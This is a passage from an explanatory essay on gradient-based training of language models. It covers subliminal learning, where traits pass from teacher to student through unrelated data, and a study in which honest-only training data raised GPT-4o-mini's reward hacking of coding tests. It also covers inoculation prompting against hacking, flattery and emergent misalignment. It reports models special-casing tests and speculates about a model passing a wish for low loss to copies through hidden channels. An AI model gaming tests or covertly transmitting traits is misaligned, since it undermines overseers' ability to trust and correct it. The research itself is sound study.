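where η is the step size and Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns swapped, carries the error back to the parameters. To compare this step with d, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

step · d = η (Jd) · (Jd) = η |Jd|²

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The student's first step therefore points at least slightly towards the teacher, unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. With cross-entropy, the average push on each score is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The same derivation then gives η times the variance of the score changes, which is also never negative.

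If d was a small gradient step that improved the teacher at some task, a small step in a similar direction also improves the student at that task, even if the inputs have nothing to do with it.

A network with parameters u and v shows what happens when the starting weights differ. Its score for "owl" is u, its score for a certain number is u + v, and both parameters start at zero. Training on owls raises the teacher's u by 0.2. Two students then take one step of size 0.5 towards the teacher's number score. The first student computes its scores as the teacher does. In the second, weights other than u and v have the opposite sign, so its number score is v − u.

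| Network | Number score | Change in u | Change in v | New number score | New owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | u + v | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Student with the teacher's starting weights | u + v | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student with other starting weights | v − u | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Both students match the target perfectly, but one comes to favour owls and the other to disfavour them. The target determined what they would output for the number, while the other changes depended on their existing weights.

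The theorem covers only the first step, and later steps start from different parameters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that a term pointing towards the teacher's task persists over many steps, but other terms join it. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measured the result in a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

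The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps. Its average similarity to the direction that would improve classification was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still copied the spare outputs just as well. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from a very weak bias in the updates.

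The quantity |Jd|² can also be close to zero for the trait that matters. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing while still classifying digits normally. They then trained students to copy only the teachers' digit outputs. A narrow, simple network picked up about 41% of its teacher's rate of confusion, but two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up essentially none. In another experiment, transfer weakened when the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point.

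### What language models pick up

In the owl experiment, the teacher and student have identical parameters and differ only in their prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) links the theorem to this case by measuring the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the model's internal activity. Adding this change, called a steering vector, to a model without the prompt had largely the same effect as the prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the new preference.

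This also helps explain why some preferences fail to transfer. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make Qwen name those animals, and students did not learn to prefer them. Transfer therefore depends on what the model already represents strongly. But students also learned random vectors from their teachers, though this produced no visible trait, so an update can install a direction that doesn't correspond to any concept in the model.

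Skills can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on data unrelated to counting. The best steering vector reached only 48.8%, and the researchers found no system prompt that matched the student. The students in these experiments performed worse than their teachers, but they had learned more than a preference that a short instruction could have produced.

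Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and that with LoRA it was strongest at intermediate ranks. The rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix. That study used the same learning rate throughout. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred preferences best. After training on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 LoRA named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

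Those two students had the same targets and starting weights, so neither the targets nor the starting weights fully determine the result. Feng and colleagues suggest that learning a preference is a simple change that accounts for many lists at once, while memorising the lists takes a more complicated change. On this account, restricting the update or adding more lists favours the simple change. They also found weak transfer between different base models, so transfer does not require shared starting weights.

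In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained some students on the teacher's sampled tokens and others on its full probabilities. The full probabilities are a more exact target, but at the start of training they produced gradients in nearly the same direction as the sampled tokens did. Both sets of gradients aligned poorly with the teacher's steering vector.

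The new preference can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student later named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. A preference like this is closer to a role, or to a habit tied to a cue, than to a motive of the student's own.

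The behavioural reading can't explain subliminal learning, because the student writes nothing during training and the trait is absent from the text it reads. The effect depends on the starting weights, which supports the computational reading. But the theorem holds for any small change d, including one that gave the teacher an ability the starting network lacked, so it doesn't limit what can be learned this way. The teacher must already have the trait, however. If one model came to want low loss, it might pass this on to copies of itself through unrelated text, but that wouldn't explain how the first model came to want it. Ordinary web text also comes mostly from people and from models with other starting weights.

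### Correct answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) kept the bad behaviour out of the answers but not the reasoning. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by handling that test as a special case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing a special case, and the model wrote one 28% of the time.

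The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed the few remaining hacks they found with an automatic judge or by reading the answers, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples twice, once with the original system prompt and once without its encouragement to hack, and then tested both models on new problems of the same kind. Training with the original prompt lowered the hacking rate. Training without the encouragement raised it significantly above the untrained model's rate, even though every training answer was honest.

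The push y − p may explain why. About 32% of the examples contained reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests. The model had written this reasoning under the original prompt, so with that prompt it already gave such sentences a probability of roughly 32%, and the pushes on them nearly cancelled out. Suppose that without the encouragement it would write them only 2% of the time. The average push towards them is then 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30. The honest code at the end gets a much smaller push if the model would usually have written honest code anyway.

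Among other models, the same 146 examples made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. This fits the same account, because the honest endings would be the more surprising part for a model that usually cheats. In every model, though, training without the encouragement led to more hacking than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, since it carried over to other base models. They think subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

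The experiment is weaker evidence about hidden computation than its title suggests. The suspicious reasoning was part of the target text, so training directly made it more probable. Several commenters suggested training on the code alone, and Azarbal agreed that this would be informative. If hacking still rose, something other than the written reasoning would have to be the cause. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

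### The argument over credit

Turner, who had first suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad generalisation, called the result a win for the idea that "reward reinforces previous computations". He had withdrawn similar wording in 2022 as untrue in general. He gave himself and Pope credit for the result, arguing that before his essay most people had thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick, and that few had expected a model's reasons for an action to affect how it generalises.

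Oliver Daniels, a commenter, objected that before 2022 researchers had already widely discussed models that receive high reward for the wrong reasons. Another commenter said that the result follows from thinking about how policy gradients work, and that the good parts of shard theory are mostly an explanation of policy gradients for AI safety researchers, who needed one. Someone replied that they doubted the researchers had needed it, but credited shard theory with drawing attention to the possibility of shaping a model's goals by choosing rewards carefully. A commenter who supported Turner thought that coming up with the hypothesis was the hard part, even if many people would have guessed the result once they heard the design.

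The formula y − p predicts the direction of this result without any reference to shards, so the result is not evidence for anything in shard theory beyond the ordinary account of gradients. Turner's way of thinking did lead him to propose the experiment, which is a reason to value that way of thinking as a source of ideas. One comment identified a more specific disagreement about how strongly a network's path through training determines where it ends up, but the experiment did not measure this.

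The most useful objection came from a commenter who distinguished two claims. The first is that when a model reaches a correct answer through written reasoning, training on the whole text makes that reasoning more likely. This is clearly true. The second, Turner's older claim, is that training reinforces the computation that produced the text. But the gradient changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the tokens more probable, and that could strengthen a different computation. The commenter still thought Turner's claim largely true. The student that learned to disfavour owls is an artificial example of how the second claim can fail, because it matched its teacher's number score through a different computation.

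### Asking for the trait during training

Removing a prompt that encouraged hacking made the model hack more. Inoculation prompting instead adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on simple mathematics problems with answers in capitalised Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. They also trained a model on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every example. When tested without that instruction, this model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When they replaced the instruction with one about capitals, the resulting model still often used Spanish but rarely wrote in capitals.

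Suppose an answer begins with "LA", and the model chooses among four possible first words:

| First word | Probability, no instruction | Push | Probability, told to speak Spanish | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.97 | −0.97 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| THE | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| La | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| LA | 0.01 | +0.99 | 0.01 | +0.99 |

The push on the correct word is 0.99 either way. But a parameter that raises the scores of both Spanish words equally receives the sum of their pushes, which is 1 minus the total probability of Spanish. This is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 without the instruction and 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 with it. A parameter that favours capitals gets 0.98 in both cases. Since the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training has little left to teach except the capitals. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation: the instruction makes the trait less surprising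 and so reduces the pressure to change the model in general.

This is a problem for any simple claim that training strengthens whatever computation is active. The instruction makes the computation that produces Spanish more active during training, but the model ends up speaking less Spanish. Under the activation-times-error rule, a computation that is fully active but already gives the right answer barely changes.

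In another experiment, Tan and colleagues changed only what the model had learned beforehand. They first trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob", then fine-tuned it on the capitalised Spanish answers with that prompt in place. The prompt reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did, but it did not work without the earlier training. Matching training about a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

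The method also works on traits that matter for safety. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code otherwise produces, and the model still learned to write the code. Tan and colleagues suggest that requests for insecure code for teaching purposes work the same way, by giving the model an explanation for the flaws.

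*Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested whether the best instructions are those that bring out the trait most strongly before training, as the 1 − p factor would suggest. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked was 0.57 for reward hacking in Mixtral, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But small changes in wording sometimes made a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

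The result for the Qwen 2 base model is harder to explain. None of the instructions made it hack before training, yet they still reduced the hacking it learned. The starting value of 1 − p cannot explain this if hacks were unlikely with or without the instruction. The model may have learned early in training to link the instruction with hacking, and the instruction would then have reduced the error more, but Wichers and colleagues did not test this. They think the instructions failed to bring out hacking before training because the model had not been trained to follow instructions.

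*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broader misalignment before training, possibly because the model refused. Even after inoculation, Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with a system prompt that only described the kind of code the model writes. In preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues, inoculation's protection against hacking and toxic replies seemed to weaken as training went on, perhaps because the model gradually lost its original understanding of the instruction.
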